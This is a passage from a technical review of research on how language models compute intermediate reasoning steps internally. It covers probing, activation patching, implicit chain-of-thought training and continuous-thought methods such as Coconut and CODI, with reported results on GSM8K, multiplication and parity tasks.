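The probes' accuracy for the digit the model was about to write rose sharply between layers 15 and 20 and reached about 92% in the top layers. For isolated three-digit sums, probes at layer 5 already recovered the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the result could be recovered only in much deeper layers. The model thus finishes the sum in roughly the last third of its layers.

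If one addition takes that many layers, few remain for another that depends on it. But the probes show when the model finishes, which may be later than necessary. A sum that is output at the last layer doesn't need to be ready any earlier. Three-digit sums are also harder than the single-digit ones that Qwen2.5-7B often did two at a time.

The gap between the inputs and the result is also evidence that the probes don't do the arithmetic themselves. A probe that did should have found the result at layer 5, where it had all the digits it needed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes instead refine incomplete information about the result that the deeper layers contain.

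That information is sometimes more accurate than the digit the model writes. On a set of isolated sums, half of which the model got wrong, probes read the first digit of the correct result more than 90% of the time. Probes trained on isolated sums could also tell correct from incorrect steps in the word problems with about 85% accuracy. But when asked to redo 178 wrong steps that a probe had flagged, the model corrected at most 11.8% of them.

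A probe that placed the digits along a straight line performed poorly at every layer, while one that placed them in a circle did well. Kudo and colleagues' probes give each digit its own score, so they do not require the digits to lie along a line.

### Planning which quantities to compute

A model can work out which calculations it needs before it does any of them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* by training a transformer modeled on GPT-2 from scratch on artificial school math problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another. The sentences are in random order, and some of the quantities are irrelevant to the question.

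One problem has six sentences about classrooms and backpacks at two schools, and asks how many backpacks Central High has. All calculations are modulo 23, so that large numbers do not cause mistakes. The solution goes as follows:

```
School daypacks per dance studio:     17
Messenger backpacks per film studio:  13
Film studios at Central High:         17+13 = 7
School daypacks per film studio:      12+13+7 = 9
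Backpacks per film studio:            9+13 = 22
Backpacks at Central High:            7×22 = 16
```

The other two sentences are about Riverview High, and the solution skips them. The trained model solved 99% of new problems of this kind and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. To do this, it must identify a useful quantity before it writes its first line. Nothing in the sentence about dance studios shows that it is relevant, so the model has to work backward from the question to the number of film studios, and from there to the daypacks in the dance studios.

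Probes showed that the model had identified all the necessary quantities before it wrote anything. Even before the question appeared, probes could detect which quantities depended on which others, including dependencies that no question required. Some of the model's mistakes were predictable from its hidden states before it started to write.

This doesn't contradict the results from Qwen2.5-7B. The plan records which quantities the solution needs, and the model can form it before computing their values. But planning also takes layers. Ye and colleagues found that a model with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters, although both models wrote out their steps. They attribute this to the work the model has to do without writing. The tree model in Brinkmann and colleagues' study has a similar difficulty with its first branch.

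*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) criticizes an earlier version of the paper for using training and test problems that are "extremely unnatural in several respects". This matters for the result on planning because the training solutions never contain an unnecessary step, so the model can only match them if it plans. People's written solutions do include unnecessary steps, and a model trained on them has less need to plan so precisely. Ye and colleagues avoid claiming that their findings apply directly to large models such as GPT-4. Kudo and colleagues add that the study didn't test causal relationships, so the probes alone cannot show that the model uses the plan they detect.

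### Moving one hidden state from a chain of thought into a direct answer

The hidden states behind a written step contain more information than the step's words. To find out how useful that extra information is, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K with two prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other only for the answer. They took the hidden state of a single token from the chain of thought, used it to replace the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue.

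| Questions answered correctly | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| With a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| With at least one of the patches | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the questions on which the chain of thought had gone wrong. But a question counts as solved there if any patch worked, and the researchers tried every token of the chain at every second layer. For Llama, a chain of 179 tokens allows nearly 3,000 attempts. Only 18% to 33% of individual patches succeeded, depending on the layer.

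Many of the successful patches also didn't produce the answer straight away. The model ignored the request for a bare answer and wrote out the steps again. For Llama, the success rate depended strongly on what it wrote after the patch:

| Text after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full steps in words | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One shortened step | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 10.8% |

When the model gave only an answer, it did little better with the patch than without it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the new steps that the patched state causes the model to write.

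The position of the useful states supports this reading. The success rate for Llama fell from 33.6% for states in the first quarter of the chain to 22.0% for those in the last, whereas late states should work best if hidden states collected results as the solution went on. States from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states from numbers about to enter a calculation. The best single location in the first quarter solved up to 80% of the questions, but only if the model could write enough tokens. When it could write fewer than 25, the last quarter did best, so late states do sometimes contain the answer.

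Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single states contain enough information to solve the task. To check whether any disturbance would help, they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of these patches still gave the correct answer. This shows that the content of the state matters, but not whether it has to be about the question. A state from any chain of thought might lead the model to reason in steps, which a random vector doesn't do. Patching in states from a different question's chain of thought would test this.

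### Directions built from the successful patches

In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about movies. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had led to the correct answer ($c^+$) and those whose patches had not ($c^-$). They then computed the direction

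$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

and rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point that way, once, before the model wrote anything.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Direct answer after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

After the rotation, the models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, compared with about 200 to 250 for a chain of thought. They still wrote short intermediate steps when a question required calculation. On one arithmetic problem, Llama wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48, although its full chain of thought had given 80.

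The accuracy figures are not comparable with ordinary test scores, because the researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions. They tried many states for each question, checked which ones led to the right answer and averaged those. On a yes-or-no question, this could just mean averaging the states that make the model write "yes". Mehrafarin and Konstas hope that a model could learn to predict the direction from the question alone, but leave this to future work.

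Averaging the directions of all questions in a task and applying this average to each question gave accuracy no better than the unchanged direct prompt. A general push toward writing steps therefore can't explain the gains, and the directions must contain something specific to each question. This could be either the answer itself or a good start on the solution, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

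### Decisions that are readable before the first written word

Some outcomes are decodable before a model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to reason at length, on two benchmarks. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the later decision with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four cases. (AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example where the model calls a tool than to one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.)

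The researchers also pushed the hidden states toward or away from a tool call. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music, but with the push, its written reasoning justified setting the volume to 100. However, the push continued during the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden state before the first word.

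David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that even for math problems, a probe could predict after only four tokens of reasoning whether the model would eventually get the answer right, with an AUROC of 0.84. This doesn't mean that the model already had the answer, because it can represent a problem as hard without having solved it. The AUROC fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, which suggests that the probe relied partly on difficulty. David also stopped the model after 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be too long.

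A yes-or-no choice needs less serial work than a long calculation. To decide whether to call a tool, a model can compare the request with all the available tools at once, which takes few layers however many tools there are. The decision is a single bit, so even a slight leaning toward yes or no makes it partly predictable. In a long calculation, each operation depends on the result of the one before, and a rough leaning doesn't determine the final digit.

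Kudo and colleagues point to the same contrast in a 2025 study by Cox. Using a probe, Cox could predict the final answer from the end of the prompt on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, which a model can often do from general knowledge. The probe performed poorly on a logical deduction task, where the model has to combine several statements.

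## Training a model to carry out the steps across its layers

Most of the models in the previous section put off their arithmetic until they wrote the solution, even when they had enough layers to do some of it earlier. Training can change this. With implicit chain of thought, a model learns from written steps but then has to answer without them. Yuntian Deng and his co-authors developed two ways to train such a model. One teaches it to use another model's hidden states, and the other gradually deletes the written steps.

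### Predicting a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, used three networks with the same number of layers: a teacher, an emulator and a student. The training has four stages:

1. The teacher learns to write out the steps. For 12×3, it writes 6+30 before the answer.
2. The student learns to answer with the help of the teacher's hidden states. One vector from each layer of the teacher replaces the student's own hidden state at that layer, just after the problem.
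3. The emulator learns to predict those vectors from the problem alone, one per layer.
4. The emulator and the student train together on problems and final answers.

After this, the system no longer needs the teacher. The emulator reads the problem and passes its predicted vectors to the student, which answers straight away.

A chain usually has more tokens than the teacher has layers, so the researchers had to choose which states to use. From layer $\ell$, they took the state at step token

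$$t_\ell = \min(\lfloor 1+\Delta(\ell-1)\rfloor,\ T),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the chain and $\Delta$ sets the spacing. If the spacing stretches over the whole chain, a teacher with 12 layers and 47 step tokens contributes its layer 1 state at token 1, its layer 2 state at token 5, its layer 3 state at token 9, and finally its layer 12 state at token 47. The emulator therefore has to reproduce a little more of the teacher's work in each layer. On products of two four-digit numbers, this diagonal selection gave 100% accuracy in validation. Taking every vector from the first step token gave 29.9%, about the same as training on answers alone.

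Word problems added a difficulty because they often have several correct solutions. If someone has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write the total as 30+25 or 25+30. An emulator that minimizes its average error would predict a vector halfway between the two, which matches neither. The researchers instead had the emulator predict a separate vector for each possible next token, along with that token's probability. This raised validation accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

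Joint training in the last stage raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9% with the larger of two GPT-2 models, but only to 13.0% when the emulator's weights stayed fixed. Before joint training, the emulator's predicted tokens resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards they were no longer interpretable, so the finished system may not follow the teacher's method.

This system also does more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The emulator is a second network with an LSTM that processes the states from its layers. The system took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to answer as a single GPT-2 answering directly.

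### Deleting the written steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs only one model. They first train it to write its steps, then delete the steps from the training examples a few at a time. Here is how this would look for 13×21 = 13+260 = 273, with the digits of every number in reverse order:

```
Stage 0:  3 1 × 1 2 = 3 1 + 0 6 2 = 3 7 2
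Stage 1:  3 1 × 1 2 =   1 + 0 6 2 = 3 7 2
Stage 2:  3 1 × 1 2 =     + 0 6 2 = 3 7 2
Stage 3:  3 1 × 1 2 =       0 6 2 = 3 7 2
Stage 4:  3 1 × 1 2 =         6 2 = 3 7 2
Stage 5:  3 1 × 1 2 =           2 = 3 7 2
Stage 6:  3 1 × 1 2 =             = 3 7 2
```

If $x$ is the problem, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the step tokens and $y$ the answer, the model minimizes

$$-\log P(y,\ z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x),$$

where $s$ is the number of deleted tokens. In the main experiments, $s$ grew by 8 per epoch. The chain for two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so the last step disappears after about 31 epochs.

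Each deletion changes the task, and this can make training collapse. Four choices help to prevent that:

- Resetting the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. It keeps statistics on past updates, which become misleading when the task changes.
- Occasionally deleting more tokens than the schedule requires. The number of extra tokens $o$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-4o}$, so it is zero 98% of the time. The rare exceptions prepare the model for the next stage.
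- Deleting from the beginning of the chain. The researchers suspect that early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread them over all the positions of the problem. Late steps depend on earlier ones, which leaves fewer positions for them.
- Deleting slowly. At 16 tokens per epoch, training failed.

In a test on seven-digit numbers, accuracy briefly fell to zero even with all four measures, but then recovered. Leaving out any one of them prevented a full recovery. Success also depended on the random seed, as the model learned the task in only one of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers.

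### Results on multiplication and word problems

The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on answers and with fine-tuning on full chains. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 Medium has 24.

| Task and model | Direct answer | Teacher's hidden states | Gradual deletion | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5×5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
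| 5×5 digits, GPT-2 Medium | 2% | 96% | – | 100% |
| 9×9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 0% | – | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | – | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | – | 51% | 68% |

Gradual deletion brought GPT-2 Small to 95% accuracy on five-digit numbers in 2024, so its 12 layers are enough for the task. The 2023 results had suggested otherwise, because the earlier method reached only 10% with that model and 96% with one that had twice as many layers. Deng and colleagues point out that the earlier method puts all the reasoning into the states at one position, the end of the problem, while deletion lets the model use every position.

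GPT-2 Small also managed nine-digit numbers, although it has 12 layers and the chain has 246 tokens. The products of individual digits don't depend on one another, so a model can compute many of them at once, and the result doesn't show that GPT-2 Small did 246 dependent steps in one pass. With 11-digit numbers, it could no longer carry out the whole chain internally. A version that still wrote part of the chain got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote all of it.

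The gains on GSM8K were smaller, and Phi-3 hardly improved. Mistral's 51% was still high for a direct answer in 2024. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 44% without written steps.

### Steps that appear in order across the layers

To find out what gradual deletion does inside a model, Yu examined a Mistral 7B model trained with this method on GSM8K. The test problems were chains of equations like the one from E=8 to A=B−1 in the first section. Yu counts the starting value as a step, so that example has five steps but four operations. Yu used a separate probe for each layer and value to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

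In three-step problems, the probes could read the values one after another, with accuracy for each value starting to rise once accuracy for the previous one had reached a certain level. The same values appeared at later layers in longer problems. Accuracy for the second value rose sharply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the earlier values appeared, but the model reached its last layer before the fourth and fifth did.

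Accuracy fell along with this. The table also includes Qwen2.5-72B, which had no training in implicit reasoning and was only told to answer directly. Yu tested two format changes that leave the number of operations the same: reversing the order of the equations and dividing every number by 10.

| Model | Format | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (trained) | Original | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
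| | Reversed | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| | Divided by 10 | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (prompted) | Original | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| | Reversed | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
| | Divided by 10 | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% |

The original answers are spread evenly over 20 values, so Mistral's 4.8% on five steps is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, answered nearly every question correctly in every format when they wrote out their steps.

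Yu concludes that Mistral ran out of layers, and the probes support this. But a fixed number of layers per operation can't explain why the second value appears later when more equations follow it. The accuracy scores alone can't measure depth either, because dividing the values by 10 reduced Mistral's score on three-step problems from 78.2% to 10.0% without adding any operations. The model had learned to work without written steps on school word problems, so bare equations may already have been unfamiliar.

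### What a probe at the last token can miss

In Qwen, the probes detected the starting value and the final answer, but hardly any of the values in between. The answer was detectable only in the last layers. Yu suggests that Qwen guesses the answer from experience instead of working through the steps.

A score of 65.2% with 20 possible answers is much too high for blind guessing, so the model must combine the numbers in some way. The probes show only that its intermediate values are not linearly readable at the last token. There are at least two ways to get the right answer without leaving them there:

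- The model could compute each value at the line that defines it. The last token would then only need to fetch the result of the final line or two.
- The model could take the shortcut of adding the numbers in pairs, and so never compute some of the intermediate values.

The first method more easily explains the large drop for reversed equations. A token can't attend to later tokens, so when A=B−1 comes first and E=8 last, the model can't compute any value until it has processed nearly the whole problem. A model that added up all the numbers at the end would probably depend less on their order. This evidence is indirect, and probing every token, as Kudo and colleagues did, would be a better test.

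The Qwen test may also have missed weak signals because, to save computing time, Yu stored the model's weights in only 4 bits and averaged the hidden states of each pair of layers. The probes still found the first and last values.

The successful probes of the trained model also have a limitation, because attention may have copied a value to the last token from an earlier position, where the model computed it several layers before. The order of the curves suggests that the model works step by step, but Yu didn't replace any hidden states to check whether each value depends on the previous one.

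When the equations were reversed, probes on Mistral found only the starting value. So gradual deletion had not taught the model a general procedure for following dependencies, even though its values appeared in the right order on the original problems.

### Where a multiplication model keeps its partial products

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined an implicit chain of thought in more detail. They used gradual deletion to train a transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model has two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest size for which the method worked.

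Call the digits of the two numbers $a_0,\dots,a_3$ and $b_0,\dots,b_3$, starting with the ones. To find digit $k$ of the product, the model needs every pair of digits whose positions add up to $k$, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the digit before:

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor.$$

For 12×34, the running sums $\hat c_k$ are 2×4=8, then 2×3+1×4=10, then 1×3+1=4, where the final 1 is carried from the 10. These give the digits 8, 0 and 4 from right to left, or 408. The middle digits are the hardest. For two four-digit numbers, $c_3$ depends on ten digit products, including those that affect it only through the carry.

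The heads in the first layer each attend to one pair of digits and leave the result at the position where they are working. The heads in the second layer later collect these results. When the model predicts $c_2$, for instance, it reads from these positions among others:

| Position | Digit pairs stored there by the first layer |
|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ |
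| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ |

The model thus uses the positions of the problem and of the answer digits it has already written as storage, similar to the register tokens in the tree model. A probe at the last token of the prompt would miss the work stored at other positions.

A head outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit, which identifies the pair without multiplying them. Bai and colleagues found the storage positions from attention patterns, which can't prove that the model uses what it stores there. They also changed individual input digits, and the output digits responded as the multiplication rule requires. Probes could read the running sums much more accurately from this model than from one trained only on answers.

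### Enough layers, but the wrong training

With ordinary training on problems and answers, the same small model got fewer than 1% of the products right. A much larger one did no better:

| Layers | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Problems and answers | Under 1% |
| 12 | Problems and answers | Under 1% |
| 2 | Gradual deletion of written steps | 100% |
| 2 | Problems and answers, plus the running sums as an extra target | 99% |

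Two layers are therefore enough for this task, so ordinary training fails for another reason. The model quickly learns the first two digits of the reversed answer and the last one, and later $c_2$, but it never learns $c_3$ to $c_6$. Training continues to adjust the weights to correct these middle digits, but the model stays at a solution that ignores many of the pairs they depend on, and small changes to the weights don't improve that solution.

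The last row of the table shows how Bai and colleagues repaired this without any written steps. They attached a simple linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output $\hat c_k$ at each digit of the answer. The extra loss is the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}(z_k^h-\hat c_k)^2,$$

where $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$. To make it small, the heads have to gather all the digit pairs that matter. The model then learned the middle digits as well, with $c_5$ last.

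Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. In the earlier experiments, GPT-2 Medium, which was pretrained on text and trained on ten times as many multiplication problems, reached 76% accuracy on four-digit numbers without steps. A specialized model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. A model with 321 parameters that only combines neighboring cells can do the multiplication when the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid.

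### Why missing steps are harder to learn from

Theorists have studied the same problem with a harder version of parity. The input has many bits, but the answer is the parity of only $k$ of them, and the model has to learn which ones. The written steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result is left. With 16 relevant bits, the successive levels have 8, 4, 2 and 1 results.

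Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, measure difficulty by $r$, the number of inputs a model has to consider together because no smaller selection of them would help. A written step that combines two earlier results has $r=2$. If the first level of steps is left out, the model has to predict each result at the next level from four bits at once, so $r=4$.

They analyzed a simplified transformer with one attention layer. During training, the signal that points to the right inputs shrinks in proportion to $m^{-r}$, where $m$ is the length of the context. For this signal to stand out from random noise, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as

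$$m^{2(r-1)}.$$

The number of examples needed scales as $m^2$ for pairs and $m^6$ for groups of four, where $m$ is the number of context tokens. With 16 tokens, learning from groups of four would take about 65,000 times as many examples as learning from pairs, if the constant factors are equal.

In an experiment on 16-bit parity, the researchers replaced levels of reasoning steps with special tokens that contain no text. As they hid more levels, the number of training steps needed for perfect accuracy rose to 314,000. Adding a loss that made each special token encode the missing results kept this number below 34,000. This loss works much like the running-sum target for multiplication, since training still provides the intermediate values that the model doesn't write.

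The extra loss also helped Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with 3 to 10 steps. With all the steps hidden, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 95.0%, compared with 100% for a full chain of thought. These models still had a few extra tokens, which gave them more computation than an ordinary direct answer.

Deleting the written steps gradually can avoid the jump from combining pairs to combining larger groups. Once a model has learned to compute the deleted results in its hidden states, it again only has to combine pairs to learn the next level. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for hidden parity with $\log_2 k$ layers. The training schedule deletes one level at a time, and each layer learns one level. The number of examples needed grows only as a fixed power of the input length, whereas comparable training without steps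 does no better than chance.

They also trained a four-layer model on 30-bit inputs, with 16 relevant bits. Its error jumped after each deletion, then fell back to almost zero, and its final accuracy was 100%. Each layer attended to exactly the two results it had to combine.

However, Huang and colleagues partly built in this division of labor. They set by hand which positions each layer could update and restricted what each position could attend to. They also replaced deleted steps with blank positions instead of shortening the text, which gave the model extra places to store results.

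### Shallow models, wide layers and unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that even a simplified one-layer transformer can learn hidden parity by gradual deletion of the written steps, so a model doesn't always need one layer per deleted step. The transformer adds up the relevant bits, and a fixed function then returns 1 if the total is odd. The written steps only help it learn which bits to add.

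Small transformers were trained to track a state over 15 to 25 inputs, mostly by adding numbers modulo $n$. Each setup was run 30 times, and a run counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Training on full chains worked, while training on answers alone failed. Gradual deletion also often worked, even though most of the models had only four layers, and some runs succeeded with just one.

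With the same number of parameters, wider models did better than deeper ones. On lists of 25 numbers modulo 7, models with 25 layers did poorly, even though they had one layer for every step. The successful models therefore probably process many inputs in parallel. Yu's Mistral seemed to work through its values in sequence, so the outcome of gradual deletion may depend on the model and the training problems.

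The choice of $n$ also mattered, and adding modulo 11 or 13 was harder to absorb than adding modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that primes are harder because a model can't split the problem into smaller ones, as it can for 15 by tracking the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. This doesn't explain why 16 was easier than 13, since their construction splits a number only into powers of different primes, and 16 is already a power of 2.

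They also found that a strict schedule isn't always necessary. Models trained from the start on a mixture of chain lengths, with a hint about how long the answer should be, learned both to answer directly and to write the full chain.

The main drawback was lower accuracy on inputs distributed differently from the training data, such as lists with unusually high or low totals. Models that wrote every step lost little or no accuracy on these lists, but accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted more of the chain, even in runs that stayed nearly perfect on lists like those in training.

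## Feeding hidden states back in place of written tokens

Gradually deleting the written steps also removes the extra passes they gave the model. Continuous thoughts keep those passes without the text, because the model's last hidden state becomes the next input and goes through all the layers again.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the method under the name Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A special marker after the question switches the model out of text, and a second marker switches it back for the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a formula for what happens in between:

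$$h_t = F(x, e_1,\dots,e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is a pass through all the layers, $h_t$ is the last hidden state, and $e_1,\dots,e_t$ are the vectors fed back so far. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged.

With six thoughts, a 12-layer model can send information through seven passes, or 84 layers in a row, before it writes its answer. After gradual deletion, the same model would send it through only 12 layers.

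Training starts with full written chains and replaces the steps from the beginning. With two thoughts per step, the stages for a three-step problem look like this:

```
Stage 0:  question   step 1   step 2   step 3   answer
Stage 1:  question   2 thoughts   step 2   step 3   answer
Stage 2:  question   4 thoughts   step 3   answer
Stage 3:  question   6 thoughts   answer
```

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage $k$ as the average of

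$$-\log P(s_{k+1},\dots,s_M \mid h_k, x),$$

where $s_{k+1},\dots,s_M$ are the steps that remain in writing and $h_k$ is the state that stands in for the earlier ones. In practice the loss also covers the answer. Nothing requires a thought to encode the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. Training is slow, because each thought depends on the one before and the model has to compute them in sequence.

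Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with GSM8K and two sets of logic problems about made-up creatures. In the harder set, ProsQA, the categories form a network with many dead ends, and the model has to find a path through it. The table includes versions that went through the same training stages but had filler tokens or nothing in place of the fed-back hidden states.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
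|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, filler tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 percentage points. But the model that had nothing in place of the steps did nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from the training stages. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits the model on the logic problems.

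The GSM8K results are better evidence for the added depth. Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with filler tokens, which had the same stages and the same number of extra positions but didn't feed its last hidden states back. Coconut still scored well below written steps.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected in *CODI* that Coconut's training stages cause the model to forget what it learned earlier. Their method trains in a single stage. The same model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer, and as the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A small network adjusts each thought before it enters the next pass.

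A third loss links the two tasks. Both end with the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\left|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\right|,$$

where $M$ is the number of layers. This loss adjusts only the student's side. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and the two prediction losses. The thoughts have no targets of their own, so the model can use them in any way that leads to the right state at the colon.

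The teacher's chain omits the last step, which contains the answer. If it were included, the teacher could copy the answer from it, and the teacher's state at the colon would hold little of the reasoning. Including the step reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the third loss instead reduced it to 24.5%.

| GSM8K accuracy | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.1% | 30.9% |
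| Gradual deletion | 30.1% | 19.0% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | – |
| CODI | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| Written steps | 44.1% | 61.6% |

CODI matched written steps on the smaller model and was about 2.7 times as fast, but on the larger model it was 6 points behind. The written steps were bare equations. When the training chains were in full sentences, which take longer to write, CODI was 5.9 times as fast.

Shen and colleagues read the thoughts by applying the model's output layer to them. On problems that CODI solved, the expected intermediate results were among the five most likely tokens 97% of the time when there was one result, and 75% when there were three. Thoughts that decoded to a result often alternated with thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful, and the researchers suggest that one calculation may take more than one pass. When they trained GPT-2 to write just the decoded results, its accuracy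 was only 34.0%, so the thoughts may contain more than those numbers.

### Several search branches in one thought

A written step has to name one option, but a continuous thought is a vector and could represent several at once, for example as the sum of their individual vectors. Hao and colleagues propose that Coconut uses this to do a breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level.

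As evidence, they interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words and recorded the probability of each category it might name. In one problem, Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reachable only through another of the four categories, "grimpus". So the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

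Any language model that is unsure of the next word produces a spread of probabilities, so a spread doesn't prove that the model is following several branches. The proposal has firmer support in theory from *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), in which Hanlin Zhu, Shibo Hao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that decides which points in a network can be reached from a starting point. Each continuous thought holds many search paths at once, so the transformer can do this with at most as many thoughts as the network's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest path between two points.

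In the made-up tree from the section on small transformers, a search of this kind would reach the following nodes from the root, 2:

| Thought | Nodes reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 3 |
| 2 | 5, 12, 0, 7 |
| 3 | 11, 1, 10, 13 |
| 4 | 14, 9, 15 |
| 5 | 6, 4 |

After five thoughts, the search has reached the goal, node 6, without choosing between nodes 8 and 3. A written chain that starts from the root has to choose between them straight away.

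For a network of $n$ points, the best earlier result for written steps needs on the order of $n^2$ of them. This compares two methods that work, though, and a shorter written method might exist. Zhu and colleagues list a proof that none does as future work. (The limit that Amiri and colleagues proved for finding paths applies only to hard attention.)

Zhu and colleagues also report that trained models learn the solution the researchers constructed, which is surprising because each training example shows only one path. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyzes how training could still produce this solution, using problems in which exactly one of two candidate points is reachable.

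However, the ProsQA results show that a model can do well on search problems without any thoughts. No ProsQA problem takes more than six steps, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the whole search may fit into one pass. A trained model could hold several branches in a thought without needing them to solve the problem.

### Intermediate values in CODI's thoughts

The polynomial task allows a more direct test, because each state depends on the one before and researchers know every correct value. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer on it with CODI's method, using six thoughts.

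In the earlier example, the inputs 7, 3 and 4 give the states 7, 22 and 39 modulo 50. This is a two-hop problem, and the model has to find 22 before it can find 39. The logit lens gave the middle state an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six thoughts, and linear probes could read it almost perfectly.

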